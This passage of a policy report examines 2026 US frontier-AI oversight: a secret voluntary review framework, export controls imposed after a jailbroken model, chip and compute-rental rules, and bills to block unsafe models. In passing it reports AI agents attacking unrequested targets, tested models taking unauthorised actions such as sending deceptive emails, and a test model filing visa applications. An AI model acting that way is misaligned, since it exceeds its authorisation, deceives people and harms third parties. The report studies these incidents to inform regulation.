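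A developer that joins can ask whether a model it is building will count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses with officials. The partners are meant to use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before the public gets it, but Trump set no limit on how long only they could have access.

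The tests cover only hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from safety, which includes giving AI systems human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had placed more emphasis on safety.

The order never mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Trump only told the lead agencies to consult Commerce through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. But the institute already had agreements to examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs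 Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

Commerce ended up with a larger role than the order suggests. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that by October the department was managing the reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce therefore both examines models and can restrict them through BIS.

Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. This means only that the order itself creates no such power. Another clause preserves the powers departments already have by law, including Commerce's powers under ECRA. A further clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so Anthropic could not have used Trump's promise to fight the June letter.

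Just Security argued that mandatory approval would need a statutory basis, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt without one. Commerce cited a statute in its letter to Anthropic, but no judge ever ruled on whether that statute was sufficient.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, five weeks before the framework was due, officials asked OpenAI to delay the public launch of its new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer them only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On the same day, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, so two leading developers now had models that only government-approved customers could use.

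OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", though it considered cooperation the best way to reach wider access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, DW).

The limit was still in place when Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Sobhan's report the next day gave no date for a public launch. For a time, a request restricted OpenAI more than what remained of a legal order restricted Anthropic.

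The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think-tank essay, argued that the executive order had really created a system of compulsory approval and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The two cases differ. The request to OpenAI resembled the process Trump had described, in which partners get a model before the public does. But there was no agreed threshold yet and no time limit on the partners' stage, so OpenAI had no published rule to cite if it thought the wait was too long.

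### The framework of August

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In June Trump had made the tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework. When asked about this, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

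Officials briefed a group of companies the next day, and most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

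During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that many earlier proposals ignored companies' use of their own unreleased models. The framework covers that use, but only during the review.

The framework left several important matters open, at least to outsiders. Nobody had published a list of trusted partners or said whether foreign governments could be among them. The accounts also don't cover what happens if officials find a serious problem and the developer wants to release the model anyway, which is when a voluntary system most needs a rule.

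The framework exempts open-weight models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. Nolan notes that this leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington, though a voluntary American review was unlikely to cover them anyway. The exemption matters more for American developers, because one that expects a difficult review can avoid it by publishing the model's weights. BIS's 2025 rule had the same gap. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

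The secrecy also made it harder to recruit companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some worried that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

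By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what remained unknown.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could tune their models to published tests and attackers would like to know which hacking tasks worry the NSA. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not who can take part or which partners get early access.

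### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which suggests that no court could enforce it.

Curi reports that some officials also thought outside audits and direct reports to company boards could have consequences under securities law as serious as government oversight. Directors who had received a clear warning would presumably find it hard to tell investors later that they knew nothing, which might make a board more careful. But securities law mainly protects investors, so it would do little for a hospital that lost its patients' records to an attacker.

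Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members.

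Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Trump's June order used the term "artificial intelligence", but by October the task force's leaders were calling existing AI companies "SI companies". An official who mentions "super intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary commercial model.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting 120 days of work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. By the end of that period, around 12 February 2027, it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

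At its first meeting, the force asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". This scope is much broader than the June order's and might include AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, which a test of hacking ability alone could miss.

The White House said participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Kupor told Axios fixed legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. BIS's 2025 threshold for model weights gives his view some support, because it measured training rather than hacking ability. Kupor also said the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among agencies.

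Michael's task is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

In its first two weeks, the force commissioned a study and demanded incident reports but made no rules. In early December it had about ten weeks left.

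### Export controls as a stick

The accord was only morally binding, and the force had announced no powers of its own, but a White House official named export controls as one possible "stick". In an interview published on 19 October, the news site The Information asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were, according to Stan, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

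Michael used Anthropic as his example, saying it had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. In other accounts, more than four hours passed between the government's first call and the letter, so he may have been counting from a later refusal. He said people could count on the president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

A voluntary system needs a way to deal with developers that won't cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warns that Trump's framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. A company with a dangerous model may also have a lot of revenue at stake, so a request might not be enough to make it wait. If officials hold a strong power in reserve, they may rarely have to use it.

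Officials have to decide what should trigger the control, which is difficult. If they restrict only models that are dangerous in foreign hands, a developer with a safe model can refuse a review without much fear, whereas restricting companies that don't cooperate makes refusal risky whatever the model can do. Michael defended controls as a way to make companies cooperate, but a model does not become more dangerous because its developer is slow to answer officials' calls. The June order could fit either approach, because Anthropic's model had a known jailbreak and the company declined to withdraw the model.

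Commerce moved closer to restricting uncooperative companies when it lifted the June order. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. One commitment was to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Anthropic could therefore lose the right to sell an existing model abroad because of a disagreement about a future one.

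Michael supports this drastic tool even though Curi places him among the officials who are wary of new AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, by contrast, have encouraged some oversight. Michael has also questioned the motives of companies that ask for regulation, suggesting that they want the government to stop their rivals from getting ahead. His positions are compatible if he mainly objects to general rules. A threat against one company doesn't burden the others, but it also leaves that company without a rule for judging whether officials are treating it fairly.

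### Whether a developer can refuse

HSF Kramer advises companies that not taking part in the review is risky because export controls could be imposed suddenly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

A developer concerned only with lost time could reasonably refuse a review. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, which is less than a 30-day review. If refusing raised the chance of an export-control order by 25 percentage points, an illustrative figure, the order would have to last more than 120 days for refusal to cause a longer delay on average than a full review.

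Developers still have good reasons to fear an order more than a delay. An order can take away a model that customers have already built into their products, as Legion had with Fable 5, and the developer can't tell them when it will return. An order also arrives without warning and damages the developer's reputation as a supplier, whereas a review can fit into a release schedule, perhaps alongside the developer's own final tests.

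Cooperation doesn't remove that risk. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5 before release and worked with officials to reduce the dangers. Commerce still sent its letter three days after the launch. If a company expects the same treatment whether or not it volunteers for review, the threat gives it less reason to do so.

Companies also have reasons other than fear to take part. All five companies with CAISI or institute agreements signed them before the June order, and a developer may learn something useful from government testers. Developers that already wanted outside tests can reasonably call the review voluntary. It is much less voluntary for a company that would refuse the review on its merits, because officials have told it they might impose controls and have already done so once.

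### The arrangement against the five tests

The review is much better aimed at dangerous hacking than the June order. It examines what a model can do before anyone can misuse it, and it protects against American attackers as well as foreign ones. But it can't catch everything, as Amazon showed by quickly bypassing Fable 5's heavily tested safeguards. The agencies must also work within existing budgets.

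The voluntary review covers nearly finished models, so it might come too late to prevent incidents during development, such as the July break-in by agents that OpenAI was still evaluating. The planned reporting system could help officials respond, but only after an incident has happened.

Attackers who want a substitute for a delayed closed model often won't find an equally capable open one within 30 days, because most estimates put open models at least two months behind the best closed ones. They could more easily turn to a closed rival whose developer had refused review or already completed it. The exemption for open models will matter more if these models catch up, because a review would then delay a closed model while anyone could download a similar open one.

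A review before release disrupts customers less than a shutdown, since nobody loses a model they are already using. The developer bears more of the burden, especially if its researchers can't use their best model for a month. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding details of many models would attract hackers.

Government testing can also cause harm. Nolan reports that in July, tests by Britain's AI Security Institute led Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to take 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. American reviewers would need to take similar risks seriously.

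The arrangement is fast and flexible, which matters when models change every few months. Officials got OpenAI to stage a release less than four weeks after Trump signed the order, without a new law or a lawsuit. They can also change their tests as models improve, whereas Congress might take years to replace a number in a statute.

The weakest part of the framework is how officials make decisions. The NSA's director applies a secret threshold, and the public accounts of the framework describe no way for a developer to appeal if it thinks officials have misjudged its model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for legislation because a future administration can easily undo executive measures. A law could also give developers a right to challenge decisions.

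There is plenty of room for favouritism. Three large developers commented on the draft, while smaller ones could not read the final version. Officials help choose the partners that get early access, and a bank on the list could repair its systems before its competitors saw the model. Nvidia staff attended the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports open models and had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Outsiders can't check whether he influenced the exemption for open models.

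Michael's role creates a similar problem. He manages the government's relations with AI developers while the Pentagon is in a dispute with Anthropic, and he said in the same interview that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. Even if he treats Anthropic's safety reports fairly, the company has reason to doubt that he will.

The threat could also make companies less honest. Michael wants developers to report jailbreaks promptly, but he also defends the export controls that followed Amazon's jailbreak report in June. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model may now prefer to fix it quietly, although hiding it would be dangerous if officials found out. It has less reason to hesitate to report a rival's flaw. Michael could reduce the problem by promising that companies will not face controls solely for flaws they report early and repair.

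## Controls on chips and rented computing power

Anthropic, which lost two products to an export control in June, is also one of the strongest supporters of export controls on chips. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but many people with no commercial stake also support controls on chips while opposing them on models.

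Governments can control chips partly because chips are physical and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing them. A government can therefore restrict the supply by dealing with a handful of firms. Developers also need chips in huge numbers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000, and cites forecasts that a training run could need millions by 2030.

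Chip controls mainly restrict who can build frontier models, rather than who can use them. Under these controls, a Chinese laboratory has to settle for a smaller training run, but a Canadian lawyer can still use an American developer's models.

BIS imposed the first broad controls in October 2022, on advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment for China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) expanded them a year later. From November 2023, according to guidance from BIS (2026), exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's offices or data centres in other countries. BIS added further controls on chips and chip-making equipment in December 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was not enforced, would have extended chip licensing worldwide. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS,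 2026) loosened the policy in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Exporters had to show that these sales would not delay American customers' orders, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of that chip's American sales.

### The November 2026 rule

These controls left a large gap. A Chinese company needed a licence to install the best Nvidia chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips in a data centre there that somebody else owned. BIS moved to close the gap with its interim rule of 19 November 2026.

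Under the rule, anyone exporting advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is based there. This applies wherever the data centre is. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. A data centre can still rent a few hundred chips to a Chinese start-up without a licence, but not the tens of thousands that a frontier training run needs. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres count together.

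The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after installing the chips. Those that already had such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide each application on its merits. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, because it considers them less of a threat. That exemption may be hard to police, since a company can use the same chips to train a language model.

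A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS thinks chips sent to these five countries are unusually likely to end up somewhere else. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one even if all its customers are local. Both need a licence to supply a large Chinese customer.

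American companies are easier for the US government to inspect and prosecute, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage over local firms.

BIS chose a safer legal approach here than Commerce took against Anthropic in June. It controls the export of the chips according to how the buyer will use them, so it does not have to argue that renting computing power is itself an export. This legal basis is weaker when a data centre changes its customers years after importing its chips, because nothing crosses a border then. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects contestable.

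The approach leaves a gap inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad. No chip leaves the country, so nobody needs an export licence. The Remote Access Security Act, which was before the Senate in June, might let BIS restrict this.

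The rule had effects almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for some data centres, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It is too early to tell how much computing power Chinese laboratories will lose.

### Rhodium's scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, estimates the possible effect. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, under two policies.

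Under the transactional policy, President Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the government stops smuggling, enforces the controls on remote access and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium also varies its assumption about how quickly China expands its own chip production.

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
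|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But the policy may also affect how much China produces. If strict enforcement made China build chip factories faster than it otherwise would have, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, and it would have given up the revenue for no lasting gain. It would still have a much larger lead in 2027.

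How much that matters depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also treats the dispute as fundamentally about timelines. Someone who expects AI systems to start building their own successors within two years will care most about the 2027 column, while someone who expects slower progress should worry more about Chinese factories.

Rhodium considers an inconsistent policy between the two more likely than either one, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the government first stops chip smuggling and the unregulated rental of computing power.

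IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China that year and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's leading chip, it would obtain less than four times as much. The figure of 31 is best read as an upper limit, since nobody expects smuggling to stop completely.

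### Slowing the United States by slowing China

Some safety advocates support chip controls because they want American companies to develop AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) combines his proposals for pacing AI development with a call for "holding the line on export controls". As Rhodium explains the reasoning, if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. People dispute all five of the argument's premises.

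In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI development has become too fast to be safe. His reasons are that AI systems now do much of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in July OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it to make their models safer. By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, treats recursive self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI development, according to Rhodium. The July attack is evidence for Amodei's concern, but it doesn't show how much time developers need.

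The premise that the United States can't slow down alone is probably too strong. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Chinese companies learn partly from American models and algorithms, so a slower American frontier would give them less to copy or steal. But the group also thinks that a purely domestic slowdown could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain several years or even decades. Chip controls might extend the time gained by a domestic slowdown.

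**A Chinese lead would be dangerous.** Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the argument "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. Advocates who mainly fear losing control of AI would consider an uncontrollable system a threat whichever country built it, so for them the question is whether Chinese developers would be less careful. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China already requires a security assessment before any public release, and that more than 700 models had been through the filing process by the end of 2025. So Beijing is willing to regulate AI, but an assessment designed partly to control content may not detect that a model deceives its developers.

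**Denying chips to China slows its best laboratories.** IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that H200 sales at the maximum allowed in January would have raised China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. That suggests the controls were keeping a lot of computing power from China. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. That limit matters less to someone who wants a few years to make AI safer than to someone who wants permanent leadership.

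The weakest premise is probably that the United States would use its lead to slow down. The country has had chip controls since 2022, and its companies have spent those years developing AI as fast as they could. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, describes slowing China and helping American companies pursue more advanced AI as two parts of one strategy. Chip controls make an American slowdown easier but don't require one. Without a domestic limit, advocates who support the controls may only help widen the American lead in a race they wanted to slow.

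Some supporters also argue that controls help with negotiations, because China has little reason to accept a mutual slowdown while it expects to catch up. Washington could then offer to relax the controls as part of a deal. But the offer only works if Beijing believes it. If Beijing sees the controls as a permanent attempt to hold China back, it has less reason to negotiate and more reason to build its own chips.

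### Objections to the chip controls

Critics argue that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report with that conclusion. But China has kept pushing for self-reliance even when Washington loosened the rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe how Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying H200s, although they were better than the available Chinese chips. This weakens the claim that selling more chips would keep China dependent on American ones. The 2022 controls may still have started a drive that nobody can now reverse. If so, this is a better argument against having imposed them than for lifting them today.

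It is easier to show that chips are being smuggled than to measure how many. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 to a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment by value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the average price in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade was $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests that many were AI servers. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and relies partly on private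 sources, so outsiders can't fully check its total.

A supporter of the controls quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* replies that even leaky controls make AI development much more expensive for China. He thinks technology to verify a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, and notes that Nvidia has reportedly built it. Congress has considered making it compulsory. Chips seem better suited to this kind of enforcement than model weights, since a smuggler can't copy a chip.

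The lost revenue matters because, as Reinsch argued, sales pay for the next generation of products. The loss is small while chips are scarce, since Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers instead of China. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If that boom ended, the Chinese market would be much harder to replace. Huang and his allies also argue that selling to China gives the United States influence over it. But American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

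The objection that Chinese models have narrowed the gap despite the controls is harder to answer. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. If several times as much computing power has produced such a small lead, doubling the computing advantage might not add much.

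Supporters can reply that strict controls haven't been tested, because Chinese laboratories have been renting and smuggling restricted chips, and that the gap might have closed sooner without any controls. Both replies are plausible, but neither is evidence that stricter controls would work. Distillation may explain more of the narrowing, and chip controls do little to prevent it. Developers can watch for customers who are collecting a model's answers to train their own. Anthropic has also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models since September 2025, wherever they operate.

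### Chips and model access on the five tests

Chip controls are better suited to the risk that a rival government will build its own powerful model. They do nothing about jailbreaks or an American company losing control of its own system. They also take effect slowly, because if a laboratory can't buy chips this winter, the models it releases may not be weaker until next year.

Chips have far fewer substitutes than hosted models do. A Chinese laboratory that loses its data centre in Malaysia has to use weaker Chinese chips, find a smuggler or rent from someone else. BIS has tried to make renting harder.

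Chip controls harm fewer people. Nvidia loses sales, and data centres in five countries face extra paperwork and delays, but ordinary customers don't suddenly lose a product. Data centres with Chinese tenants may be badly affected, though they have 90 days to apply for a licence.

The decision-making is only slightly more open than in June. BIS published the November rule with a numerical threshold that any company can read, and it invited comments. But *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS had already put the rule into force without prior notice. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (2026).

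Chip companies may also have too much influence. Rhodium describes reports that Commerce paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November, after the reports appeared. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits.

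Both kinds of control encourage other countries to depend less on the United States. A customer who no longer trusts that American models will stay available can download a Chinese one, but replacing American chips takes years of investment in factories. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. The threat may get Malaysia and Singapore to cooperate, but it also gives them a reason to welcome Chinese chips once those are good enough.

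## Proposals for a law that lets government block an unsafe model

Chip controls don't let the US government decide whether an American model can go on sale. For now, the government relies on a voluntary review with unpublished rules and the threat of another order like the one Anthropic received in June. The main alternative is for Congress to pass a law that sets a public threshold, requires tests, and lets an agency block a dangerous model if it gives written reasons that the developer can challenge in court.

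Anthropic asked for a law along these lines on 10 June, two days before Commerce sent its order.

### Amodei's proposal in June

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois because legislators could not yet tell which dangers would appear or how to test for them. Amodei thought the hacking ability of Mythos Preview had removed that uncertainty.

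He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check each model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

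Anthropic (2026) published a detailed version, its *Advanced AI Framework*, with the essay. It would apply to companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for the four dangers, publish the results, and report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review each risk report. Fines would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue.

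The framework is less specific than the essay about blocking models. Anthropic offered legislators several options and said they could start with a lighter one. In the most detailed option, an agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

OpenAI had published its own blueprint eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that OpenAI would make CAISI testing compulsory before release but would not let CAISI stop the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish tests on time.

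### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In an open letter published on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the signatories' request as help with tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, not an immediate slowdown. A law to block individual models is a different request, though a government that wanted to pace development would probably need one.

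SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

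The letter left others to work out the tools. IFP has since recommended that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

### The November plan

Amodei argued for slower development in September, and in November he outlined a law to achieve it, with five principles. He still opposed a pause, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable.

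*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access". *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks.

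The biggest change since June is that the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train". This power would cover dangers that a test before sale misses, such as the theft of an unreleased model or another break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents in July. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is how the June order looked from outside.

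The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers could not use a much stronger model to help build its successors until after a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Testers would have that time to look for faults before they could carry over to the next model.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, while Amodei suggested at least 60 days for everyone. The difference is some evidence for his view that voluntary restraint has limits, since a company that waits alone falls behind competitors that don't. Anthropic also put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

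The last principle is to control how fast abilities advance across the industry. In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power spent on improving models or blocking models that reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second option, according to Parekh, because it rewards companies for making models safer. But it is much harder to administer, because a model's abilities are more open to dispute than a count of chips.

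### What Congress is considering

In June, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its framework, that the proposed blocking power went beyond any existing proposal in Congress. The main draft at the time was the Great American AI Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan said Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her.

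Members of Congress have since proposed much stronger powers. In July, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a "duty of care" (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm). The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

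Three serious bills on frontier AI existed by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had drafted the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive, while Schiff's goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before any release.

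| Proposal | Who would examine the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI, before release | Test the model, but not block it |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer and an independent evaluator | Seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model in use |
| Lieu's bill, July | Not part of the emergency power | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
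| Amodei's principles, November | Agencies or licensed testers, with evaluators inside the company | Block release, training or internal use |
| SAFE AI Act and FRONTIER Act, December | Evaluators under a new Commerce regulator | Block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, December | Evaluators under a new Commerce regulator | Refuse the approval that every release would need |

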